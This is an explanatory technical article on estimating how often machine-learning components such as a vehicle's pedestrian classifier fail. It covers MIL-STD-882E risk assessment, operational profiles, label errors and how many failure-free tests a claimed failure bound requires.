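# Estimating failure probabilities of machine-learning components through statistical testing

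## How MIL-STD-882E rates risk and why it treats software differently

Machine-learning components, such as an image classifier that detects people in a vehicle's camera feed, are parts of a larger system that get their behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Statistical testing means running a component on a large sample of the inputs it is likely to meet, counting the failures, and estimating how often it is likely to fail in use. Engineers have long tested valves and relays in a similar way. How strong a safety claim this testing can support for a trained model depends on the number of tests, the source of the inputs, and what the assessor is willing to assume.

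US military programs have to fit the result of such a test into rules that predate the widespread use of neural networks. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out the common method by which program offices and contractors identify hazards, rate the risk of each one and decide who must formally accept that risk. It covers hardware and software from design through disposal. It binds a contractor when the contract calls for it, and even then only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory unless the contract names further tasks. The appendices, including the one with the most useful numbers, are guidance.

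### Hazards, mishaps and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. If an uncrewed truck relies on an image classifier to stop for people and the classifier misses someone, the missed detection is a causal factor, the truck moving toward that person is the hazard, and hitting them is the mishap.

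The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Here the mishap is the collision, and its probability depends on the classifier's failure rate, whether someone is in the road, and whether a remote operator or that person's own reflexes prevent the collision.

Analysts place the mishap in one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers a lost work day, moderate reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less is Negligible. A mishap has to meet only one of a category's criteria. The criteria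 concern what could happen, so the truck's collision with a pedestrian is Catastrophic even if most such collisions would not kill the pedestrian.

Probability has six levels. The Department of Defense describes each in words, and Appendix A adds example figures.

| Level | For a single item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
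| B, Probable | Will occur several times in its life | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible | From 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen in the item's life | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| F, Eliminated | Impossible, because the hazard is gone | None |

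The Probable and Occasional bands each span a factor of ten, but Remote spans a factor of a thousand, so a hazard at 1 in 2,000 gets the same letter as one at 1 in 900,000. The table is only an example, but the one-in-a-million threshold for Improbable also appears in the mandatory text, as what analysts "generally" take that level to mean.

The figures also lack a unit. Appendix A defines the frequency as mishaps divided by some exposure, which can be the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. The choice of exposure can move a hazard several rows. If the truck has a probability of 5 in 10 million of hitting someone on any given mile, the hazard is Improbable per mile, but over a service life of 100,000 miles the probability is roughly 1 in 20, which is Probable. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in a safety supplement for its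 Arnold Engineering Development Complex, therefore treats a hazard probability without a stated exposure period as meaningless. MIL-STD-882E requires each program to document the numerical definitions it uses, so a reader can at least find out which exposure the analysts chose.

Severity and probability together give a code, such as 1A for a Catastrophic mishap that is Frequent, and a matrix turns each code into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. For a Catastrophic mishap, the level is High from Frequent down to Occasional, Serious at Remote and Medium at Improbable. It never reaches Low unless the program removes the hazard, and training, warning signs and protective equipment don't count as removing it. The users' representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The truck's risk therefore needs that concurrence unless the probability of the mishap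 is below one in a million.

Under MIL-STD-882E, "appropriate and representative quantitative data" on how often a hazard occurs are generally preferable to qualitative analysis for estimating its probability. If a program has no such data, analysts use the standard's verbal descriptions of probability. This passage makes no exception for software, but a limited one appears a few pages later.

### Paragraph 4.4

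In paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense states that risk assessment for software, and for systems that software controls, "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". It gives the reason that the probability of one software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It adds that software is generally application-specific and that its reliability parameters do not lend themselves to being estimated the way hardware's are. It therefore requires that "another approach shall be used", one that considers how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software exercises over the hardware.

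This is sensible for the software the drafters had in mind. A pump manufacturer can look up how often thousands of the same pump have failed in other machines, but no comparable record exists for a routine written for one missile launcher. Copies of the routine are identical and do not wear out, so any fault is present in all of them and is triggered by the same input. Failure records for other routines in other launchers are not much help.

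Paragraph 4.4 limits the use of failure probabilities for software but does not ban them. "Solely" leaves probability as one input among others, and "difficult at best" does not rule out estimating it. The clause about historical data comes closest to a prohibition, and one could argue that it also excludes test results, since a completed test is historical data too. But the next sentence ties the restriction to software being application-specific. The objection is therefore to using records from other applications, and it doesn't apply to testing the component under assessment on inputs from its intended use. Appendix B also supports this reading, since risk assessment for software there generally rests on both quantitative and qualitative evidence.

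MIL-STD-882E therefore does not rely on a failure probability for software. A program that has a good estimate may still present it, but not as a substitute for the standard's approach to software. The "shall" in the last sentence makes that approach mandatory, though a program can get formal approval for a tailored version.

Human operators are almost as application-specific as software, yet safety staff estimate how often they err. In the Arnold supplement, the Department of the Air Force puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Analysts who follow the supplement therefore may not claim a mishap probability below level C if a major safeguard depends on a person. The estimate is crude but useful, because it stops analysts from overstating safety.

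### Degree of control and level of rigor

The other approach starts by sorting each software function into one of five control categories. An Autonomous function controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention by anyone or anything else. A Semi-Autonomous function leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also includes displays that call for immediate operator action. A Redundant Fault Tolerant function issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and the system has redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An Influential function only supplies safety-related information, and the operator can avoid a mishap without acting on it. The last category is for software with no safety impact.

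If the truck's classifier alone decides whether to brake, and nobody could intervene in time, the function is Autonomous. If an independent radar can also stop the truck with distance to spare, the function is arguably Semi-Autonomous.

The Department of Defense then crosses the control category with the severity of the mishap to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
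|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing tasks the program must carry out. At index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further analysis or testing.

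This grid resembles the risk matrix, and Appendix B contains a warning against confusing the two. The index does not depend on likelihood. An index of 1 means that the program must do more work on the function before anyone judges its risk, not that the design is unacceptable. If the program leaves the index 1 tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to system risk as High. The program manager then chooses between paying for the work and preparing a formal case for accepting a High risk.

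The standard includes testing at every index from 1 to 4 but doesn't specify a number of tests or a target failure rate. The test tasks suggested in Appendix B include regression testing, out-of-bounds testing and failure-modes testing. They don't include running the software on a random sample of the situations it will meet and counting how often it goes wrong. An acquisition program would have to add such a test for a trained component on its own initiative.

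Code analysis is difficult to apply to a trained component. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), programmers build conventional software deductively, by writing down the rules that govern its behaviour. A reviewer can read the rule that releases a brake and check whether it is right. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on its weights, a long list of numbers set by a training algorithm. The code around them is mostly multiplication and addition, and a reviewer can check every line of it without learning whether the network will miss a person in a grey coat at dusk. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy and Sivapragasam, writing as Navy safety engineers, concluded that current methods cannot analyse a trained system. They judged that the full set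 of rigor tasks would likely be impossible to perform where the system's failure could be catastrophic. They also dismissed testing every possible input, because the computation takes far too long even for small systems. Statistical testing needs a sample of inputs and a way of telling wrong outputs from right ones, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

Nagy and Sivapragasam instead recommended giving the trained component less control. If engineers can surround it with enough independent protection to reach category 3, a function with a possible Catastrophic outcome drops from index 1 to index 2, and the code analysis is no longer required. This is good advice, but the design analysis is still required, and they listed as an open question what analysing an architecture or design means when the developer has limited understanding of how the network works. They also noted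 that in many applications the trained component is the only part of the system that processes the data, so the independent protection may have no information to act on. Where the protection does exist, someone still has to estimate how often the component will need it, which requires knowing the component's failure rate.

### The standard's current status

The Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882E on 11 May 2012, the latest in a series that began in 1969. It has revised the standard once since, in Change 1 of 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says the change mainly added considerations of civilian harm and made some minor edits. The list of changes does not include paragraph 4.4.

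A fuller revision has been under way for years. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the Air Force had a draft of revision F in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning and artificial intelligence. The draft was to include a criticality index for AI, but the index was unfinished. The following month, defense standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group, whose first job was to see whether an outside standard could replace MIL-STD-882E. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

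The group then examined MIL-STD-882E itself and had listed 62 gaps by October 2024 (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). The Air Force was to prepare revision F, and later a revision G, if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. Replacing the standard with an outside one remained formally possible.

Revision F does not appear to have come out by December 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version, and the Arnold supplement of May 2026 still cites it. Heaphy's *Defense Standardization Program Townhall*, from August 2026, does not mention a revision F. For now, a program with a trained component has to work with paragraph 4.4.

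## What a failure probability means for a machine-learning component

A frozen image classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. If it misses the person in a photograph, it will miss that person on every rerun. Its answers involve no randomness, so a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 needs an explanation.

The randomness lies in which images arrive. Butler and Finelli made this point about ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software is either right or wrong on any given input, but its errors come at unpredictable times because its surroundings supply the inputs unpredictably. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, objected on the same grounds to contrasting "random" hardware failures with "systematic" software ones. A software fault is systematic because the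 same conditions always trigger it, but nobody knows when those conditions will next occur. Assessors therefore need probabilities for both kinds of failure.

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* compares running a program to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is labeled with an input and has a fixed color, white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it doesn't. The number of balls with the same label represents how often that input occurs in use, so the chance of drawing a black ball depends on how often each input occurs.

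The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands a component meets in use, and a demand is one occasion on which the component must give a correct output. The failure probability per demand, p, is the share of that distribution taken up by demands on which the component fails:

p = Σ w(x) · f(x)

Here w(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and f(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity for classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum.

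As Littlewood put it, the reliability of a product always means its reliability in a particular environment. Suppose that 90% of an uncrewed truck's encounters with people happen in daylight, where its classifier fails once in 10,000 encounters. Another 9% happen at dusk, where it fails once in 1,000, and 1% happen in rain at night, where it fails once in 20. Then the failure probability p is 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.0005, or about 7 in 10,000, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the rainy nights. If the truck moves to a base where rainy nights account for 10% of encounters and daylight for 81%, p rises to about 5 in 1,000, although the network has not changed.

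### Numbers that are easy to mistake for it

A classifier that scores 99.9% on a benchmark has failed on 1 in 1,000 of its images. That figure equals p only if the benchmark has the same mix of images as the classifier receives in use, and if the benchmark's scoring matches the program's definition of a failure. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for vehicle perception, describes a car approaching an intersection while its software fails to detect a vehicle on a collision course from the left. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects with false detections, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout. The scenario is deliberately awkward, and *EPSM* finds that performance and safety are correlated in most others.

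Benchmarks can also make a component look worse than it is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, note that standard metrics penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of each error in two driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error, so a plain count would overstate the number of critical errors by a factor of about 3 to 14.

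A model's confidence score applies to one input, whereas p applies to all the inputs the component will meet. Many classifiers attach a score such as 0.98 to each answer, and *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) describes the highest class probability as a baseline for spotting likely errors. If the scores were accurate on average over the operational profile, an assessor could get p by averaging one minus the score over that profile. But checking that they are accurate takes the same labelled test that would measure p directly.

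False-negative and false-positive rates are closer to a failure probability. *CODEI* (2025) defines them as the probability of missing an object that is present and the probability of reporting one when none is there. Each rate covers only some of the inputs, so combining them requires the base rate, the share of inputs in which an object is present. Suppose a person appears in 1 frame in 1,000, and the classifier misses 1% of those frames and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. Its total failure probability per frame is about 1 in 1,000, and 99% of that consists of false alarms. Engineers could halve the total by reducing false alarms alone, and the classifier would still miss just as many people.

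The base rate matters just as much in the other direction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions with two false positives and two false negatives. It wrongly fails to intervene in only 4 decisions per 100,000. But if just 100 of the 50,000 decisions required intervention, it missed 2% of those 100.

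Finally, a failure does not always lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway-driving runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of those runs ended in a collision. Collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic, though the share of runs with a gap of under a metre rose from 2.3% to 34.6%. For the truck, the probability of hitting someone on a given mile is roughly the number of encounters per mile, times p per encounter, times the chance that nothing else prevents the collision.

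### Frames, encounters and hours

A failure probability means little until one knows what counts as a demand. Butler and Finelli give the conversion from inputs to time. If a component handles K inputs per second and fails on each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in t seconds is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. A failure probability of one in a million per frame then gives a 3.5% chance of at least one failure per hour, and about 25% over an eight-hour day. To get the hourly figure down to one in a million, the component could fail on no more than about 3 frames in 100 billion. (Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so real failures bunch together and fewer hours contain one than the formula predicts.)

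However, most single-frame failures do no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses in a row lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing any particular 14 in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. But real misses are far from independent. Kaul and colleagues show a vehicle almost directly ahead that one detector failed to match for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all frames would almost never miss 160 in a row.

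This is why an encounter is often a better demand than a frame. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) pairs each dangerous driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For the truck, an encounter could begin when a person comes within 60 metres in its path. The component fails if it has not reported the person by the last point at which the truck can still stop. Each encounter then gives one pass or one failure, however many frames it contains. Using encounters also helps when a tracker carries information between frames. The urn model requires every trial to start from the same state, so the demand must be the whole clip and the testers must reset the tracker before each one.

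Encounters have drawbacks too. An hour of video might contain 36,000 frames but only three encounters. Whether an encounter counts as a failure also depends on the tracker, the brakes and the truck's speed, so a new speed limit means rescoring the old test. Salako and Muhammad choose a unit in between, a single call to the classifier, and acknowledge that successive calls may influence each other.

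When each demand is an encounter with a person, p is the false-negative rate per encounter. False alarms need a separate figure because they can occur on an empty road. Nuclear engineers already separate the two. In a study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, Brookhaven National Laboratory describes a reactor protection system's failure to shut the reactor down as a probability per demand, and unnecessary shutdowns as a frequency per year. A truck program could likewise report missed people per encounter and needless braking per hour.

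Converting a rate per encounter into a rate per hour requires knowing how often encounters happen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, multiplies the probability of a miss by the frequency of obstacles or degraded data, which it puts at two a day. A detector that missed 1 in 1,000 of these would miss one about every 500 days.

### Who decides that an output was a failure

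Counting failures requires judging each output, and the urn model assumes that this judgement is perfect. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes a blind person who draws balls and calls out "white" or "black" at random. The proportion of each colour reported will approach one half, whatever the urn contains.

The specification of a hand-written program is supposed to define the correct output, but for a photograph there is usually only human judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a mannequin or a pair of legs visible beneath a parked lorry counts as a person. Testers should settle such questions before the test, because afterwards they will be under pressure to excuse the awkward cases. Salako and Muhammad also require that the rule for determining the correct answer be independent of the classifier's score.

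Most image tests compare the classifier's output with reference labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong on a yes-or-no question. A perfect classifier would then appear to fail on 1% of images, and a classifier that really fails once in 10,000 would appear to fail on about 1.01%. In a million images, that is roughly 10,000 apparent failures against 10,100, and chance alone commonly shifts such counts by about 100, so testers cannot tell the two classifiers apart. Subtracting the label errors would help only if the testers knew the label error rate to within about 0.01 percentage points.

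The usual remedy is adjudication, in which reviewers re-examine every disagreement between classifier and label. At a minute each, 10,000 images would take one person about a month. Adjudication removes apparent failures that were really labelling mistakes, but images in which both the annotator and the classifier missed the person still count as successes. Such images would be very rare if the two made their mistakes independently, but a person in a grey coat at dusk is hard for both to see. If annotators overlooked half of the people that the classifier missed, the failure rate measured after adjudication would be half the true rate. Reviewers could recheck a random sample of the agreements, though the sample would have to be very large to catch rare shared misses. Staged encounters, where the testers know that someone is there, avoid the problem but are less realistic.

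Later data may show whether a safety monitor was right to let a vehicle continue. A decision to brake is harder to judge, because if no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe both cases, but their calculations don't account for uncertainty about whether decisions are labelled correctly.

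### Is machine learning better suited to testing than ordinary software?

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many trained models are statistical models and that assessors should treat them as such. Safety standards allow a system a small number of dangerous random failures. This allowance normally goes to hardware, but Braband and Schäbe would assign part of it to the model. A fuller version of the argument assumes that the component is easy to run repeatedly, that labelled data are plentiful, and that nobody has to argue that the component is logically correct.

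The premise that test runs are quick and easy is largely true of image classifiers. A computer can process stored images faster than a camera could record them, and a classifier that treats each image separately starts every trial in the same state. Control software often has to run in real time alongside a simulated machine, but testers still run it. Littlewood cites extensive statistical testing of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and an NRC meeting record describes a plan to estimate the failure probability of a test reactor's control system from simulated accidents. Checking the answers is often a greater burden than running the component. Butler and Finelli point out that it often makes a test slower than real-time operation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that computing power makes "massive testing" worth exploring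 for machine learning, but that a convincing test also needs data collected carefully enough to be representative.

Labelled data are an advantage, since a team that trains a classifier has usually paid for labels already, while a team testing a conventional program may have to build a separate way of checking its outputs. However, developers collect data to improve the model, so they often include far more rare cases than the component will meet in use. They also tend to compare many versions of a model on the same held-out images and keep the best, so its score on those images overstates its performance. A serious test needs fresh images and better labels, which cancels much of the saving. Dong and colleagues described testing based on the operational profile as "still in its infancy" for machine learning, and knew of only two recent works that explicitly took the profile into account.

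*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) considers it almost certainly infeasible to train a perfectly robust network to classify objects in a vehicle's path. It therefore estimates how often a network violates a requirement instead of trying to prove that it never does. This approach has a practical benefit, because a team that expects a few failures can leave the model unchanged and measure their rate. When a conventional program fails a test, programmers are expected to fix it, and Littlewood argues that a cautious assessor should then treat it as a new program and start counting tests again.

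The white paper goes further, arguing that machine learning is stochastic by nature and therefore suffers from random errors, which current software standards do not address. This overstates the difference between machine learning and conventional software. Training may involve chance, but once a network's weights are fixed, its error on a given image is as repeatable as any programming bug, and both kinds of component get their failure probabilities from the environment. The argument may also be unacceptable under existing standards. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concluded that the functional safety standards of the time did not allow safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour. However, one of them, IEC 61508, includes an annex on evaluating software reliability statistically, so the question is less settled than that conclusion suggests.

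Braband and Schäbe require that the data represent the intended environment and that assessors weight errors by importance instead of simply counting them. Engineers can run the tests somewhat more easily on a machine-learning component than on a conventional program, but they must also rely more on the results, because code review reveals so little about a trained network.

### Paragraph 4.4 and the trained classifier

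MIL-STD-882E gives several reasons for not relying on failure probabilities for software, and some apply to a trained classifier better than others. Whether such a probability is "difficult at best" to determine, as the standard claims, depends on how small it is. Sizewell B's protection software had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, a rate low enough to be useful but high enough to test. Experts whom Brookhaven convened for the NRC agreed that reliability models of digital systems can include software failure rates and probabilities. British defence guidance, in a reliability manual published by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), also supports testing. It treats demonstrating software reliability through tests and trials as a key part of a reliability program, using data statistically similar to service conditions.

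The objection to using records from other applications applies, if anything, more strongly to a trained classifier than to most programs, because the classifier's failure probability changes with the weather and the clothes people wear. Ten million good decisions on Arizona highways are therefore weak evidence of how reliably it will work on a forest track in Norway.

Littlewood notes that the theory for estimating the reliability of a finished program is much the same as for physical objects. But redundancy through identical copies, which can protect against hardware failures, does not help with a frozen classifier, because every copy misses the same person in the same image. The freight-train study assumes that its three detectors fail independently because they differ in training and software. Butler and Finelli doubted this kind of assumption for separately written programs, and argued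 that experiments could not justify it at the very low failure rates where designers most want to use it.

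## How many tests a claim of rare failure needs

Suppose testers want to show that the truck's classifier misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of the people it encounters. They draw 500 encounters at random from the operational profile, and the classifier detects the person every time. This is only weak evidence for the claim, because a classifier that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 would detect everyone in 500 encounters 61% of the time, and one that misses 2 in 1,000 would do so 37% of the time. The testers need enough encounters that a classifier with too high a failure rate would very probably miss at least one person.

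### The zero-failure test

In a zero-failure test, the testers choose a number of demands n in advance, and the component passes only if it handles all of them correctly. If it fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The testers want this chance to be small when p is at the limit of what the claim allows, so that an unacceptable component rarely passes by luck. The usual choice is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

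n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0, n is about 3/p. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, n is about 4.6/p. A component whose true failure probability is above the claimed bound is even less likely to pass, so the calculation covers every component that should fail.

| Claimed bound on p | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
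|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Claiming a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests.

The same formula also gives the bound that a given number of tests supports. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. For example, a surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

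*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts on average would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a 12% chance of passing all 2,100 prompts in a set as large as the largest Kaur reviewed.

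Tests that support a strong bound for all demands together may support only a much weaker one for a dangerous subgroup. If rainy nights account for 1% of the truck's encounters, a random sample of 2,995 encounters contains only about 30 of them. With no misses, the testers can claim 1 in 1,000 overall but only about 1 in 10 for rainy nights. To claim 1 in 1,000 for rainy nights as well, they would need 2,995 rainy-night encounters with no misses.

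### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the testing procedure rather than the component. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new demands and computed an upper confidence bound each time, at most 5% of those bounds would fall below the true failure probability. This approach treats p as fixed but unknown, and only the choice of test demands as random.

A component that passes a test at 95% confidence can have less than a 95% chance of meeting the claim. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement, but passing the test doesn't establish that. Suppose developers submit 1,000 classifiers for a test of 2,995 demands. Of these, 100 never fail, and the other 900 fail slightly more often than 1 in 1,000. All 100 good classifiers pass, along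 with about 45 of the others, so nearly a third of the classifiers that pass do not meet the claim. Yet the bound is wrong in only 45 of the 1,000 tests, which is within the stated 5%.

An assessor who wants to give a probability for the one classifier in hand must also say how plausible each failure rate was before the test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) does the calculation for an assessor who initially considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99%, that assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands, one fewer than the 4,603 in the table. Because the two numbers are so close, people easily confuse the statements they support.

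Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating p as 1 in 1,000 just because 99% sounds nearly certain. The remaining 1% covers every value from 0.001 to 1, and the bound alone doesn't show how bad the component would be in that case. This is a fair criticism of reporting a single bound, but the same test supports others. With 4,603 clean demands, the testers can also claim a bound of 3 in 1,000 at 99.9999% confidence. A classifier far worse than the claim would almost certainly have failed during the test.

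### When some tests fail

If the component fails k times in n tests, testers can still compute an upper bound. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula. The table shows how many tests it takes to support a claimed bound p at 95% confidence, and how often a component passes if its true failure probability is a third of p.

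| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Tests for a claim of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a component with true rate p/3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | about 4,740 | 53% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | about 6,290 | 65% |
| 3 | 7.8/p | about 7,750 | 74% |
| 10 | 17.0/p | about 16,960 | 97% |

The main drawback of the zero-failure test, shown in the last column, is that it often rejects components that comfortably meet the requirement. A component with a failure probability one third of the claimed limit fails about once in 3/p tests on average, so its chance of passing is only about 1/e, or 37%. To pass 95% of the time, a component would need a failure probability of about 1/58 of the limit.

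Butler and Finelli use the traditional names for the two errors. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad system, which the testers here hold to 5%. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one, which is 63% for the component just described. A contractor that plans only for the minimum number of tests therefore runs a considerable risk of having a good component rejected. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for both errors and gives an example in which the true rate is about half the required one. For such a component to pass 90% of the time, the contractor would need about 26/p tests by a standard approximation, nearly nine times the zero-failure minimum.

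Testers have to choose the number of tests beforehand. They can then report the bound for however many failures occur, but they may not keep testing until the result improves. A component whose true failure rate is exactly the claimed bound, p, has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test of 3/p tests. If the testers would extend the test to 4.7/p tests after one failure, the overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. If they would also extend it to 6.3/p after a second failure, the chance rises to 9.4%.

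Some bounds remain valid no matter when the testers decide to stop. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use one in a tool that chooses where to sample next as it runs. They say this takes a small multiple of the usual number of tests. Testers who cannot commit to a fixed number of tests should use such a bound from the start.

### Starting again after a fix

The example behind Littlewood and Wright's paper was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The electricity company offered to run 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence, though 4,603 without a failure would have been enough. If the software failed once and the programmers left it unchanged, a total of 6,636 simulated emergencies with no further failures could still support the claim. But a regulator is unlikely to license reactor software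 with a known fault, so the programmers would have to fix it.

Littlewood restarts the count after a fix because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that can make the program. Suppose the program fails on demand 4,001 and, after the fix, handles another 603 demands without failure. Adding these to the first 4,000 to claim a clean run of 4,603 would leave out the failure and count 4,000 successes by the earlier version of the program.

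The argument is stronger for a neural network. A programmer who corrects one line can sometimes show that the rest of the program behaves as before. But when developers retrain a network on the images it missed, every weight may change. The new network may miss people whom the old one detected, and nobody can tell from the weights whether it will. The missed images are now training data, so the new network's success on them is no evidence of how it will handle others.

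Restarting the count from zero is necessary, but a team that keeps retraining and retesting will eventually pass by luck, even if the component never improves. If the true failure rate is exactly at the bound and each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the team has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright therefore proposed taking the earlier failure into account when deciding how long to test the fixed software. Under their rule, software that fails on demand 1,000 must complete 5,635 failure-free demands after the fix, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more. The rule counts successful demands from before the fix as evidence, so it assumes that the fix did not make the software worse. They acknowledge that this assumption is not cautious enough, and it is especially hard to defend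 for a retrained network.

A simpler remedy is to start from zero with fresh data each time and make each attempt harder to pass. If a team allows itself up to ten attempts and limits the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5% in each, the overall chance is at most 5%. Each attempt then needs about 5.3/p tests without a failure, instead of 3/p.

### One failure in a billion missions

In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to the standards of civil aviation. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion missions of 10 hours each. If the software just meets it, the average time to the first failure is

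10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

This is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years, but they thought more than 10 copies would rarely be affordable for the expensive fault-tolerant systems they had in mind.

These figures are only the average wait for one failure. Bounding the failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion hours without any failure. Butler and Finelli also worked out a test that would reject a good system 5% of the time and accept one ten times worse about 1% of the time. The test has to run until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

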